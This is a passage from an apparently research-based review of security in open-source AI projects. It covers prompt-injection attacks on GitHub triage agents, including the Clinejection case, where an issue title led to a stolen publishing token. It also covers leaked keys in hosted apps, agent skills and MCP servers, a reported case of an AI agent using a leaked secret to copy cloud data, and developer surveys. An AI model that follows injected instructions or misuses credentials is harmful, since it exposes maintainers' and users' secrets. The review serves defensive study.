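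The other models' resistance had a drawback. Opus gave no answer to half of the posts, which stopped the attack but also left those issues unsorted. It still gave no answer to six posts when the hidden text was removed.

Khodayari and colleagues found lower compliance when they asked 13 models to summarise web pages containing injections. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Many of those injections were crude attempts to disrupt any AI that read the page, whereas several of the GitHub attacks were written for a particular agent.

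No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost certain in advance, because every attack was inside an HTML comment and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the model didn't also take it without the hidden text. The result confirms that removing comments blocks attacks hidden in them. GitHub already does this for its Copilot cloud agent. Removing every comment would also delete the notes that projects leave for their own agents, so Nakibly and Babo recommend removing only text hidden by outsiders. An attacker could respond by putting the instructions in visible text.

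### An attack through a visible title

The most damaging known case on GitHub began with visible text, so the census would not have counted it. In December 2025 the makers of Cline, a popular open-source coding tool, added a Claude-based agent to sort new issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher adnanthekhan, explains that anyone could trigger the agent by opening an issue. The issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. An attacker could use the agent to plant files that Cline's release process would later load, and so steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

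adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, after he published the details, but deleted the wrong publishing token when it replaced its credentials. On 17 February somebody used the token that was still valid to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the downloads at roughly 4,000.

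The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* describes prompt injection as how the intruder reportedly got in, though nobody has publicly established exactly how the intruder got the token. Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked. The damage was small mainly because the intruder chose OpenClaw, which is legitimate, harmless software.

The official notice, GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), contains almost none of this. It mentions a compromised token and rates the severity as low, but it doesn't assign a weakness class or mention prompt injection.

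### Prompt injection in security advisories

Such omissions make it hard to tell from official records how common prompt injection is. A GitHub security advisory is a public notice about a vulnerability in a software package. It lists the affected versions, the severity and usually one or more codes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software.

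The most common weakness was code injection, which appeared 24 times, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation (loading data in a way that can run an attacker's code), which appeared 22 times each. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of coding flaw specific to language models. The advisories have no field for recording whether a model was involved.

The researchers then randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories about packages with a real or possible link to language models. They labelled each by hand with one or more risks from OWASP's 2025 list. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18. This suggests that about 47 of the 260 advisories involve prompt injection, with a plausible range of roughly 30 to 70.

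Advisories therefore undercount prompt injection. In a typical case, hostile text leads the model to pass a dangerous value to a tool, and the tool runs it as a command. The advisory correctly records command injection, which tells the developer what to fix, but a search using the weakness code for prompt injection would miss the case. Advisories also cover only disclosed flaws, mostly in published packages. A badly configured triage agent like Cline's is part of a project's own automation, so it may never get an advisory.

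### Whether rare attacks excuse missing defences

A project with no agent that reads strangers' posts can sensibly ignore prompt injection on GitHub. About one post in 3.3 million is an attack, and four of five models resisted every one. Other threats are far bigger. The hidden attacks on agents reached 32 repositories in about a year, while in November 2026 attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*.

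The average understates the risk to projects that run such an agent. Most of the 142.7 million posts were probably in repositories with no agent to attack, and attackers picked prominent projects whose agents they could study. Google's Gemini CLI alone received four attacks between March and August 2026. The count is also a minimum, since it excludes visible text and covers only a small sample of comments. If the rate rises, it will probably do so with little warning. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes a September campaign against ordinary automation in which one attacker or group posted 77 hidden shell commands in 43 minutes.

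The work a defence takes matters as much as the odds of an attack. Testing an agent against realistic injections takes skill and needs repeating whenever the model changes, so the maintainers of a small project may decide they have better uses for their time. Limiting what the agent can do takes much less work. An agent that labels issues has to read them and add labels, but it doesn't need a shell, publishing credentials or permission to change code. Without a shell, Cline's agent could not have run an attacker's commands. Keeping secrets away from any automation that strangers can trigger also limits the damage from attacks that involve no AI, so a maintainer can find it worth doing without believing that prompt injection is common.

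## Secrets in AI applications, agent skills and MCP servers

If a developer has published a key, an attacker can get it without prompt injection. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, searched for such keys in hosted AI applications (called Spaces on Hugging Face), which let people use a model through a web page. Between September 2024 and December 2025, they collected 972,546 public applications from Hugging Face, the Chinese hub ModelScope, and Replicate, a service for running models.

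### Keys in source code and container images

The simplest leak is a hard-coded key, one written directly into a file. Gu and colleagues ran an open-source scanner, KeySentinel, on the text files in each application's source code and container image (the bundle of code, settings and installed software that the platform runs). They found 3,418 distinct tokens in 4,846 applications, 0.5 per cent of the total.

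| Platform | Applications collected | Applications leaking through source code | Distinct tokens in source code | Distinct tokens in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 938,602 | 3,209 (0.34%) | 2,934 | 357 |
| ModelScope | 8,604 | 191 (2.2%) | 197 | none reported |
| Replicate | 25,340 | source code not public | – | 393 |

Hugging Face has fewer distinct leaked tokens than leaking applications because some developers reuse a key. One user exposed the same OpenAI key in three applications. The most common tokens were RSA private keys (662), followed by keys for Alibaba's cloud service (145) and Hugging Face (125).

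These are strings that look like keys. Gu and colleagues don't report how many worked, and they relied on earlier evaluations of KeySentinel instead of checking its precision on these applications.

Container images can spread a key beyond the developer who leaked it. The image of an official Replicate application for fine-tuning image models contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account. The images of 76 other applications contained the same token. Gu and colleagues attribute such cases to shared base images, which developers build on without checking their contents. When a developer fine-tunes a model, Replicate also copies the training application's code into the new application, so some of the 76 applications may have received the token that way.

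Hugging Face already scans for secrets with TruffleHog, yet thousands of hard-coded tokens remained. Gu and colleagues call this a significant gap but barely explain it. The gap may exist partly because scanners detect different kinds of key. A scanner that reports only keys it can confirm with the issuing service would also miss most RSA private keys, because no single service issues them. Some of the extra secrets KeySentinel reported may also be false alarms.

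Another 65 applications on Hugging Face and Replicate had a hard-coded password meant to keep people out. One application, built at Wichita State University to help students choose a major, has an administration page that records what students submit. Anyone who read the source code could find the password to that page.

### Keys in runtime logs

Developers can keep a key out of their code by entering it in the platform's settings. On Hugging Face, this is the officially recommended method, and the platform passes the key to the running program as an environment variable. About 14 per cent of the Hugging Face applications use stored secrets. A stored key can still leak if the program prints it, because printed text goes into the application's log.

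Hugging Face showed the log button only to an application's developer, but Gu and colleagues found that any user could read the log of any public application through the site's API. The site masked its own tokens in these logs but not those of other companies. Replicate's logs were also readable, but only by someone with a random 26-character identifier. ModelScope restricted its logs to administrators.

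Searching the source code for strings that look like keys can't find this kind of leak, because the code contains only the variable's name. The researchers instead used CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, to follow each value from the line that reads a secret to any line that prints or logs it. This flagged 936 Hugging Face applications. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and confirmed leaks in 94, which suggests that about 176 of the 936 have real leaks. The paper's list of contributions presents all 936 as credential leaks, which is a large overstatement.

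The figure of 176 could be too low or too high. Reviewers rejected cases in which a program logs its key only when a request fails, even though such failures do happen. But the paper's examples of leaked secrets include a system prompt and the address of a Microsoft cloud service. Developers had stored both as secrets, but neither would give a stranger access to an account.

The tool may also have missed many leaks. The researchers read 100 risky-looking applications that it had not flagged and found two more log leaks, which they consider a low miss rate. But about 30,000 unflagged applications both use stored secrets and write to logs. If 2 per cent of them leaked, that would be 600 applications, more than three times the estimated number of real leaks among the flagged applications. Two cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and they don't show that the tool finds most leaks.

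Gu and colleagues identified 138 applications that log credentials typed in by users, such as OpenAI keys. Users have no practical way of knowing this without reading the code.

### Agent skills and the model's context

An agent skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to do a task, such as collecting data from a website. The instructions are prose in a file called `SKILL.md`, and the scripts often run with the user's permissions and keys. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on the SkillsMP marketplace on 12 February 2026.

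A program first searched the skills' instructions and code for suspicious handling of credentials, which narrowed the set to 3,156. The researchers ran each of these in a sandbox with Claude Code and a set of fake keys. Every fake key contained a marker unique to the skill, so the researchers could trace it in the output, files or network traffic. They ran each skill three times normally and three times with content that included an instruction to reveal the key. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

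They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1 per cent of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious, such as a weather skill that secretly sent the user's credential file to an attacker. The other 437 were careless, in one or more of these ways:

| How the secret leaks | Skills | Whose secret it usually is |
|---|---|---|
| The script prints or logs it | 352 | The user's |
| The developer hard-coded it | 107 | The developer's |
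| The script passes it in a command or web address | 77 | The user's |
| It remains in a temporary file, command history or cache | 5 | The user's |

The 3.1 per cent therefore combines different kinds of exposure. Only the 107 skills with hard-coded secrets, 0.6 per cent of the sample, contain a secret that anyone can read. Most of the others put a user's key somewhere it shouldn't be, often in the text that the model processes.

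Suppose the student gives *mailhand* a skill for sending messages through a mail service. The key is the harmless string `demo-1234`.

1. The student stores the key in an environment variable called `MAIL_KEY`, as OpenAI advises.
2. The skill's instructions tell the agent to run `send.py` when a draft is ready.
3. `send.py` reads `MAIL_KEY` and connects to the mail service. Its developer once had trouble connecting and added a line that prints "Connecting with key demo-1234". The line is still there.
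4. The agent software captures everything the script prints and adds it to the model's context, so that the model can tell whether the message was sent.
5. The key is now part of the conversation. If the model runs on a laboratory's servers, the key goes there with the rest of the context, and it may also remain in saved histories and logs.
6. A stranger's email asks the assistant to include its latest connection details in the reply. If the model complies, the stranger has the key.

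In an ordinary program, the printed line would have appeared on the developer's own screen and done little harm. The student also followed the usual advice about storing keys, so `demo-1234` was never in the repository and an ordinary secret scanner would find nothing there.

Secrets in plain-language instructions are also hard for scanners to detect. A sentence in `SKILL.md` might tell the agent to sign in with the password "sunflower", which has no recognisable format, or to put the user's token in a web address. Sixteen of the 520 skills leaked secrets through their instructions alone.

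Chen and colleagues say that 76 per cent of the leaks can be detected only by analysing the instructions and code together. That seems too strong, since code analysis alone picked out 2,958 of their 3,156 candidates. The instructions seem to matter most for deciding whether a skill has a good reason to send a key somewhere.

The paper also describes 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution. But 237 of the 520 leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, and reviewers classified them as vulnerable because they leaked when exposed to hostile text. For those skills, the result depends partly on how well Claude Code resists prompt injection.

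Agent software could prevent many of these leaks by masking anything that looks like a key before the output reaches the model. Some agent projects already redact secrets. A stricter approach is to keep the key away from the agent. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the company Corvic AI, describes a vault that does this. The agent names the service it needs, and software outside its sandbox adds the key to the request only if the request is going to that service's address.

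In their test, an agent made a successful request to GitHub even though its code could not find the key in its environment variables, its own request or the file locations they checked. The vault also didn't send the key to unrelated websites. All 16 checks went as expected, but this is a vendor's small test of its own product. A vault also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. *mailhand* could still send a message the student didn't want sent, even with the key in a vault.

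### MCP servers and configuration files

Obada Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covers all 21,643 entries in the official public registry of MCP servers, collected in August 2026. Code was available for 14,353, and a pattern-based scanner flagged 99 of those (0.69 per cent) for insecure handling of secrets.

Kraishan checked 42 of these findings by hand and judged 16 to be real, a precision of 38 per cent. Correcting for the false positives gives a rate of 0.26 per cent, or about 38 servers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.37 per cent. Only one person checked the findings, so another reviewer might have reached a somewhat different rate.

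The corrected figure is probably too low. The census covered at most 40 files per repository, each up to 200 KB, and skipped tests and demonstrations. It also focused on code and a few configuration formats, so it could easily miss a key in a README or `.env` file.

Kraishan separately counts token passthrough, in which a server forwards a user's token to another service. That service then has no way to detect that the server is acting in the user's place. The scanner flagged 98 servers for this, and the corrected rate is 0.54 per cent. The server's developer hasn't published a key, but the server sends the user's token further than the user may realise.

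Keys for MCP servers leak more often from the people who use the servers. To connect an agent to a server, a user writes a configuration file, which may include a key. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, reports 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Many users were following setup guides for popular servers, which show the key written into the configuration file. OpenAI and Anthropic advise against this.

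Registries can also expose secrets. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied 67,057 servers in six registries and found that configuration examples on one of them, mcp.so, can include the server owner's token. An attacker could use a leaked GitHub token to take over the server's repository and change what the server tells agents to do. A scan of the server's code would not find a token that appears only in the registry listing.

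The approval prompt in Claude Code, a safeguard, can lead to leaked secrets. Claude Code asks for approval before it runs certain commands. If the user chooses not to be asked again, it saves the approved command, including any password in it. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords and API keys, in commands saved this way in 1,994 public repositories.

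### Leak rates in public code generally

By GitGuardian's count, developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before. Of the public repositories it monitored, 5.6 per cent exposed at least one. The rates in the AI studies are much lower:

| What was checked | Share with an exposed secret |
|---|---|
| Hosted applications, in source code or image (Gu and colleagues) | 0.5% |
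| Agent skills, hard-coded secrets only (Chen and colleagues) | 0.6% |
| MCP servers, as observed (Kraishan) | 0.69% |
| MCP servers, corrected for false hits (Kraishan) | 0.26% |
| Public GitHub repositories (GitGuardian) | 5.6% |

Differences in method and project size could explain some of the tenfold gap, so it does not show that AI developers are ten times as careful. GitGuardian scans commits, the individual changes to a project, so it can find a key that the developer later deleted. The census of MCP servers covered only the files as they stood. GitGuardian also counts generic secrets, which its software identifies from how random a string looks and what surrounds it, and which made up about 45 per cent of its findings in 2025. A skill or a hosted application may also contain only a few files, which leaves fewer places for a key.

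The result also depends on what GitGuardian's detectors cover and how the company removes duplicates, as Kenney and colleagues point out about the previous year's edition. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. A fair comparison would require running the same scanner on AI projects and on other projects of similar size.

GitGuardian reports that 3.2 per cent of commits made with Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. For much of the year the Claude Code commits were about twice as long, so the rate per line of code may have been similar. By December, both groups leaked about 13 secrets per 1,000 commits.

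The yearly average of 3.2 per cent is hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly data, which peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. The fall after August is still encouraging. GitGuardian notes that it coincided with the release of a newer Claude model, but changes in who was using the tool could also explain it.

Among the careless skills with hard-coded secrets, 72 per cent had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that coding assistants spread insecure habits. But they don't give the share for skills without hard-coded secrets, and that share may well be just as high.

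### Keys that work and keys that attackers use

A string that looks like a key may be an expired key, an example from a manual or a random identifier. The only sure way to learn whether it works is to test it with the service that issued it. Of the secrets that GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files, 8.8 per cent passed such a test. The others weren't necessarily harmless, because many kinds of key have no automatic test.

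The largest count of working keys comes from *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) by Truffle Security, the company behind TruffleHog. The study covers 224 million public repositories, using a copy of GitHub assembled in August 2025 for training language models. When the company tested the keys in July 2026, 543,699 still worked. Half of these had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

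These keys appeared in about 1.1 million places, so at most one repository in 200 contained a working key. This is much lower than GitGuardian's 5.6 per cent, but Truffle Security looked only at current files and would not have counted keys revoked before July 2026.

GitHub's push protection, on by default for public repositories since February 2024, blocks an upload containing a recognised secret unless the developer overrides it. Truffle Security estimates that the default setting roughly halved the rate at which the recognised kinds of key reach public code. But 51.8 per cent of the working keys were of kinds that push protection doesn't block by default, including 51,067 connection strings for MongoDB databases.

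GitHub also deliberately lets through keys for Google's Gemini models. They begin with the same characters as Google Maps keys, so a scanner can't tell the two apart by format. Developers are supposed to put Maps keys in public web pages, so a working Maps key isn't necessarily a leak.

Evidence that somebody abused a published key is much rarer. *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), a sponsored Help Net Security article by a GitGuardian employee, describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November 2026. An AI agent searched public GitHub, found a secret belonging to an application and used it to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. Five minutes after starting the search, it was copying data from a store of other secrets. When some requests failed because they used the wrong version of an interface, the agent corrected them within about 28 seconds.

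One case can't show how often this happens, but it weakens the argument that an obscure repository is safe because nobody will look there. The agent was built on ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool, and its operator only had to state a goal in ordinary language. If searching takes this little effort, a student's forgotten project is as easy to find as a bank's repository.

Keys that never reach a public repository can also be stolen. In June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that developers had stored in its application settings and advised affected users to replace them. The disclosure doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every key. Moving a key from the code to a local file keeps it off GitHub, but malware can still steal it. In a later attack, malicious software packages collected secrets from developers' computers and build servers. GitGuardian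 analysed data from 6,943 of these machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked.

### How owners responded

Gu and colleagues sent 643 emails to application owners about leaked data and other flaws, but don't report how many owners removed or replaced a key. Hugging Face fixed several of the problems the researchers reported and paid them $2,369. The emails to owners didn't mention the public logs because the platforms had not yet fixed them. An owner who learned only that a program was logging its key might have seen little reason to hurry.

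Kraishan reported the apparently live keys through GitHub's private channels and to the services that had issued them, but doesn't say what happened as a result. Services handle such reports differently. Anthropic deactivates the Claude keys that GitHub reports to it, but according to Truffle Security, GitHub's programme doesn't require other companies to do the same.

The study of agent skills seems to have prompted a better response, but its account of the fixes is inconsistent and incomplete. SkillsMP began acting within 48 hours and removed all 83 malicious skills. Chen and colleagues say that developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the hard-coded cases, which would be 98 of the 107, but elsewhere they say that developers removed the secrets from all 107 repositories. They don't say how many of the 352 skills that print or log secrets were corrected.

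Whichever figure is right, the same secrets remained in more than 50 forks, the independent copies that other developers had made. Deleting a key from the original repository doesn't remove it from those forks or from datasets used to train models. An earlier scan by Truffle Security found 221,303 working credentials in training data on Hugging Face.

Revoking a leaked key makes every copy useless, but owners often don't do it. GitGuardian retested the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked in January 2026. Some may belong to abandoned test accounts with nothing worth stealing. A student with one OpenAI key can replace it in a few minutes, but a company may have copied the same key into build systems, container images and several repositories. GitGuardian suggests that many companies leave a leaked key in place because they are afraid of breaking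 whatever depends on it.

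## What developers say about these gaps

GitGuardian can only guess why companies leave leaked keys working, because repositories record what developers did but not why. Since 2025, several research teams have asked developers directly. Their answers explain a good deal, though developers don't always describe their own behavior accurately.

### Why model cards stay incomplete

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 reusers, whose GitHub projects load such models. They could contact only people with a public email address: 5,981 of the 90,351 producers they had identified and 20,787 of the 87,332 reusers. In April and May 2026 they emailed a random sample of each group, then a second batch of people who had been active in the previous six months.

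| | Producers | Reusers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample: answered, out of invited | 35 of 592 | 31 of 646 |
| Recently active: answered, out of invited | 15 of 105 | 64 of 1,192 |
| Overall response rate | 7.2% | 5.2% |

People who answer a stranger's email about documentation probably care about it more than most, so the survey may make practice look better than it is.

Both groups rated what matters when they choose a model to build on. These are the shares who called each item critical, the highest of five ratings:

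| | Producers | Reusers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Disclosure of the base model | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |

The percentages are consistent with about 41 producers and 72 reusers answering this question. With groups that small, the 14-point gap on licences could easily be due to chance. The order was reversed on a different question, where 23.2 per cent of reusers named licence violations among their three main worries, compared with 14.0 per cent of producers.

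Only 22 per cent of producers said that they fully document more than four fifths of their models. Asked what always or often stops them, they answered:

| Barrier | Producers |
|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% |
| Technical complexity of capturing all the details | 38.5% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28.2% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe to disclose | 17.9% |
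| Documentation feels unnecessary for this model | 15.4% |
| Tools don't support documentation well enough | 12.8% |

"Time pressure" needs some interpretation. The detailed cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes each. Somebody who has spent weeks on a model can usually find 40 minutes, so a lack of time is partly a decision about what the time is worth. (Running new tests for bias would take much longer.)

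For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers about such decisions. One had left out detailed limitations and asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses. Another developer's team had put real effort into the ethics section of its model card, but the readers he heard from thought it was good but unnecessary. He had tested the model for gender, race and age bias because the benchmark was easy to run, but not for hallucinations, because he rarely saw companies report them.

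Reusers mostly work around the gaps. They search GitHub, papers and forums, run small tests of their own, or give up and pick another model. Only 8.6 per cent of those who answered said choosing a model was hard. Ajibode and colleagues attribute this to the workarounds, a plausible explanation that they don't test. The workarounds may also help keep the cards sparse, because producers never hear from people who stop reading a card and leave.

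Ajibode and colleagues also argue that information is often misplaced rather than missing. For example, 65.0 per cent of producers put evaluation results in the README, while 37.7 per cent of reusers expect them in the model card. On Hugging Face the README is the model card, so some of this disagreement may only be about what to call the file. The mismatch over training settings is more convincing evidence, because most producers describe them in the README but many reusers look for a configuration file.

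### Where safety drops out of a project

People who build applications have concerns beyond documentation. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 developers who use existing models. They recruited 13 by writing to 667 Hugging Face users and the other five through their own contacts. They then surveyed 86 developers through Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by the same list of concerns.

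Harmful, biased or inappropriate output came up most often, in 13 of the 18 interviews. Eight people mentioned leaks of private data and eight mentioned reliability. Fewer mentioned irresponsible use (six) or malicious use (five), yet these appeared in 30.9 and 27.7 per cent of the incidents. Model cards also neglect these two risks. The survey is less useful here because every concern scored at least 4.2 out of 5 for importance, and few people will tell a researcher that a safety concern doesn't matter.

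What the interviewees described doing is more revealing:

| Stage | Practice | Interviewees, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Study the model's known risks | 5 |
| | Examine what the datasets contain | 3 |
| | Work out who will use the software and what is sensitive for them | 3 |
| Development and testing | Test the model's safety | 14 |
| | Refine the model or its prompts until results improve | 11 |
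| | Filter inputs and outputs | 7 |
| After release | Collect users' feedback about safety | 9 |
| | Monitor inputs and outputs | 7 |

Developers mainly leave out safety at the start, when they choose a model and decide what it is for. Eight of the 18 developers trusted that the companies behind their models had followed good practice. That is a reasonable way to save work, but a company that makes a general-purpose model can't know whether someone will connect it to a hospital's records.

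This finding comes only from the interviews. To keep the survey short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded every practice from the preparation stage. Among the practices in the survey, developers gave the lowest frequency scores to collecting feedback (2.86 out of 4) and keeping clear documentation (2.93).

Testing scored 3.07, although few agent projects have tests for prompt injection. Developers can truthfully report testing for safety without leaving a test in the repository. One interviewee's team, for example, picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe.

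In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) report similar accounts from 35 developers of AI agents at IBM, a company with an AI ethics board. All of them had already worked on reducing risks, but 22 said that safeguards add engineering costs, and 12 said that safeguards make the agent perform worse. Giving an agent fewer tools makes it safer, but it then does less of what the customer wanted. The developers prioritized risks to the product, such as unreliable results, over wider harms.

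### Approving what agents do

Approval prompts move part of the safety work to the agent's user. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. They recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, so there is no response rate.

Of the 107 respondents, 47.7 per cent said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them and 20.6 per cent that they approve them by default (people could choose more than one answer). Most also described limits, such as never giving an agent access to sensitive data (61.7 per cent) or root access, which gives full control of the computer (56.1 per cent). About three quarters check more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges.

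Developers become less careful with repetition and under deadlines. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything."

Observed behaviour looks much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic also paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

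If half of the testers had been reading carefully, far more of them should have noticed. The figures call for caution because the testers weren't working on their own code, and so had little to lose, and because Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. But neither reason seems enough to explain so large a gap.

People may also want control more than they use it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated agent. One group could set rules in advance, such as never letting the agent delete anything, and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran. The participants weren't developers, but 22.4 per cent of Salerno's respondents also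 refuse blanket permission because they prefer to decide each time.

### Four explanations

Suppose the student behind *mailhand* uploads the fine-tuned Llama model without Meta's licence text and writes nothing about risks in the model card. The student may not know that anyone expects these things, or may know but not have time. The student may also have thought that Hugging Face's upload form covered everything, or may think that none of it matters for a hobby project.

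**Not knowing the norm.** None of these studies tested what developers know, for example by asking what the Llama licence requires. The nearest evidence comes from developers who knew they should do something but were unsure what. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 79 per cent agreed that unclear safety policies are a problem, and one interviewee had to decide personally what counted as an "untrusted" software library. Nine of the 35 IBM developers said that agents were too new for established guidance to exist.

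Jewitt and colleagues found licence texts missing at Google and Meta. Ignorance is a poor explanation there, because both companies have lawyers who know what Apache 2.0 says. It is a more plausible explanation when individuals deal with machine-learning licences, because the duties in those licences change from one version to the next.

Developers most often explain that they know about a safety practice but lack the time, people or money for it. Besides the producers who were short of time, 83 per cent of Gao's respondents agreed that they lacked people for safety work, and 74 per cent that they lacked money or time. This explanation fits the shortage of prompt-injection tests well, since those are laborious. It fits licences badly, because many developers skip duties as quick as adding a file or starting a model's name with "Llama". Surveys probably overstate the role of these shortages,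 because "I was busy" is easier to tell a researcher than "I didn't think it was worth doing".

Developers seldom attribute these gaps to following the platform's defaults, and only 12.8 per cent of producers often blamed their tools. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because people rarely notice a default they have accepted. The repositories support it much more strongly than the interviews do. Licence files are far more common on GitHub, which offers one when somebody creates a project, than on Hugging Face. Truffle Security also credits GitHub's default blocking of recognised keys with a large drop in leaks.

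Defaults seem to work when the platform does the job itself or stops the upload. Optional fields are much less effective. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) reports that 7.1 per cent of Hugging Face models list their training datasets, and most risk sections are left blank. Reusers appear to agree that enforcement works, since a mandatory model card template was among their three preferred reforms. Producers preferred naming rules and version numbers, which would make their own releases easier to manage.

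Some developers judge safety practices irrelevant to their project or their role. The best evidence comes from Tang's interviews, in which several developers doubted that formal documentation belonged in open-source work, where people ask each other on Discord and try the model out. At IBM, 15 of 35 developers described risks as belonging to another team or lying outside their role, and one said that regulation was "not really my concern". Of Salerno's respondents, 30.8 per cent are more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects.

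Irrelevance also helps to explain how reusers treat licences. A third of them call the licence critical, yet Jewitt and colleagues found that applications built on Llama-style models almost never keep the model's kind of licence. Both findings make sense if reusers check whether they are allowed to use a model and then stop reading, because the terms they must pass on to others do nothing for their own project.

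Producers who see little demand for documentation are only partly right. Incomplete documentation was a main worry for 31.6 per cent of reusers, more than licences or security. But reusers worried most about models performing worse than advertised (42.1 per cent), and only 20.0 per cent named hidden bias. A producer who explains how to run the model but not its risks is giving most readers what they ask for. The people whom a biased or easily misused model might harm are usually not among those readers, and none of these surveys included them.

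## How samples and detectors shape the numbers

Surveys reach only the developers who answer them. Repository studies have a similar limit, since each covers only the projects that its collection method found. Researchers also differ in what they count and how they detect it, so figures for what looks like the same practice can be tens of percentage points apart. This table compares the main studies:

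| Study | Data from | Population | Filter | Unit counted | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 Hugging Face models | Has a model card | Cards | Keyword search by section |
| Rao and colleagues | July 2024 | 461,181 model cards | Has real risk text | Cards, then distinct texts | Section search, then a language model |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million Hugging Face models | Names a base model | Parent-child pairs | Metadata tags |
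| Longpre and colleagues | 2020 to 2025 | 2.2 billion model downloads | 200 most-downloaded models each week | Downloads | Metadata and human annotators |
| Han and Takahashi | January 2026 | Derivatives of a few base models | Fine-tuning or safety keywords | Cards | Language model |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | Hugging Face models | 500 most downloaded | Models | Keyword search |
| Wu and colleagues | February 2026 | 2.67 million Hugging Face models | Six months old, 300 MiB, two likes | Models | Program that measures cards |
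| Jewitt and colleagues, licence conflicts | April 2025 | 1.63 million models, and applications that load them | More than 20 likes, Python only | Links | Code parser, licence scanner, compatibility matrix |
| Jewitt and colleagues, licence texts | August 2025 | 1.92 million models, with their datasets and applications | One like or star, named dataset, Python only | Datasets, models and applications | Licence scanner |
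| Dai and colleagues | May 2026 | Agent projects on GitHub | 100 stars | Projects | Reading, helped by searches and a language model |
| *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* | August 2025 to September 2026 | 142.7 million GitHub posts | Hidden text | Posts | Two language models, then reading |
| Gu and colleagues | September 2024 to December 2025 | 972,546 hosted applications | None | Applications and tokens | Secret scanner and code analysis |
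| Chen and colleagues | February 2026 | 170,226 agent skills | Random sample of 17,022 | Skills | Patterns, test runs and reading |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | 21,643 MCP servers | Code available | Servers | Pattern search |
| Ajibode and colleagues | April and May 2026 | People who publish or reuse models | Public email address | People | Questionnaire |

Of the repository studies in the table, only the agent skills study started from a simple random sample. The others took everything they could reach or selected by popularity, content or disclosure.

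### The population sets the answer

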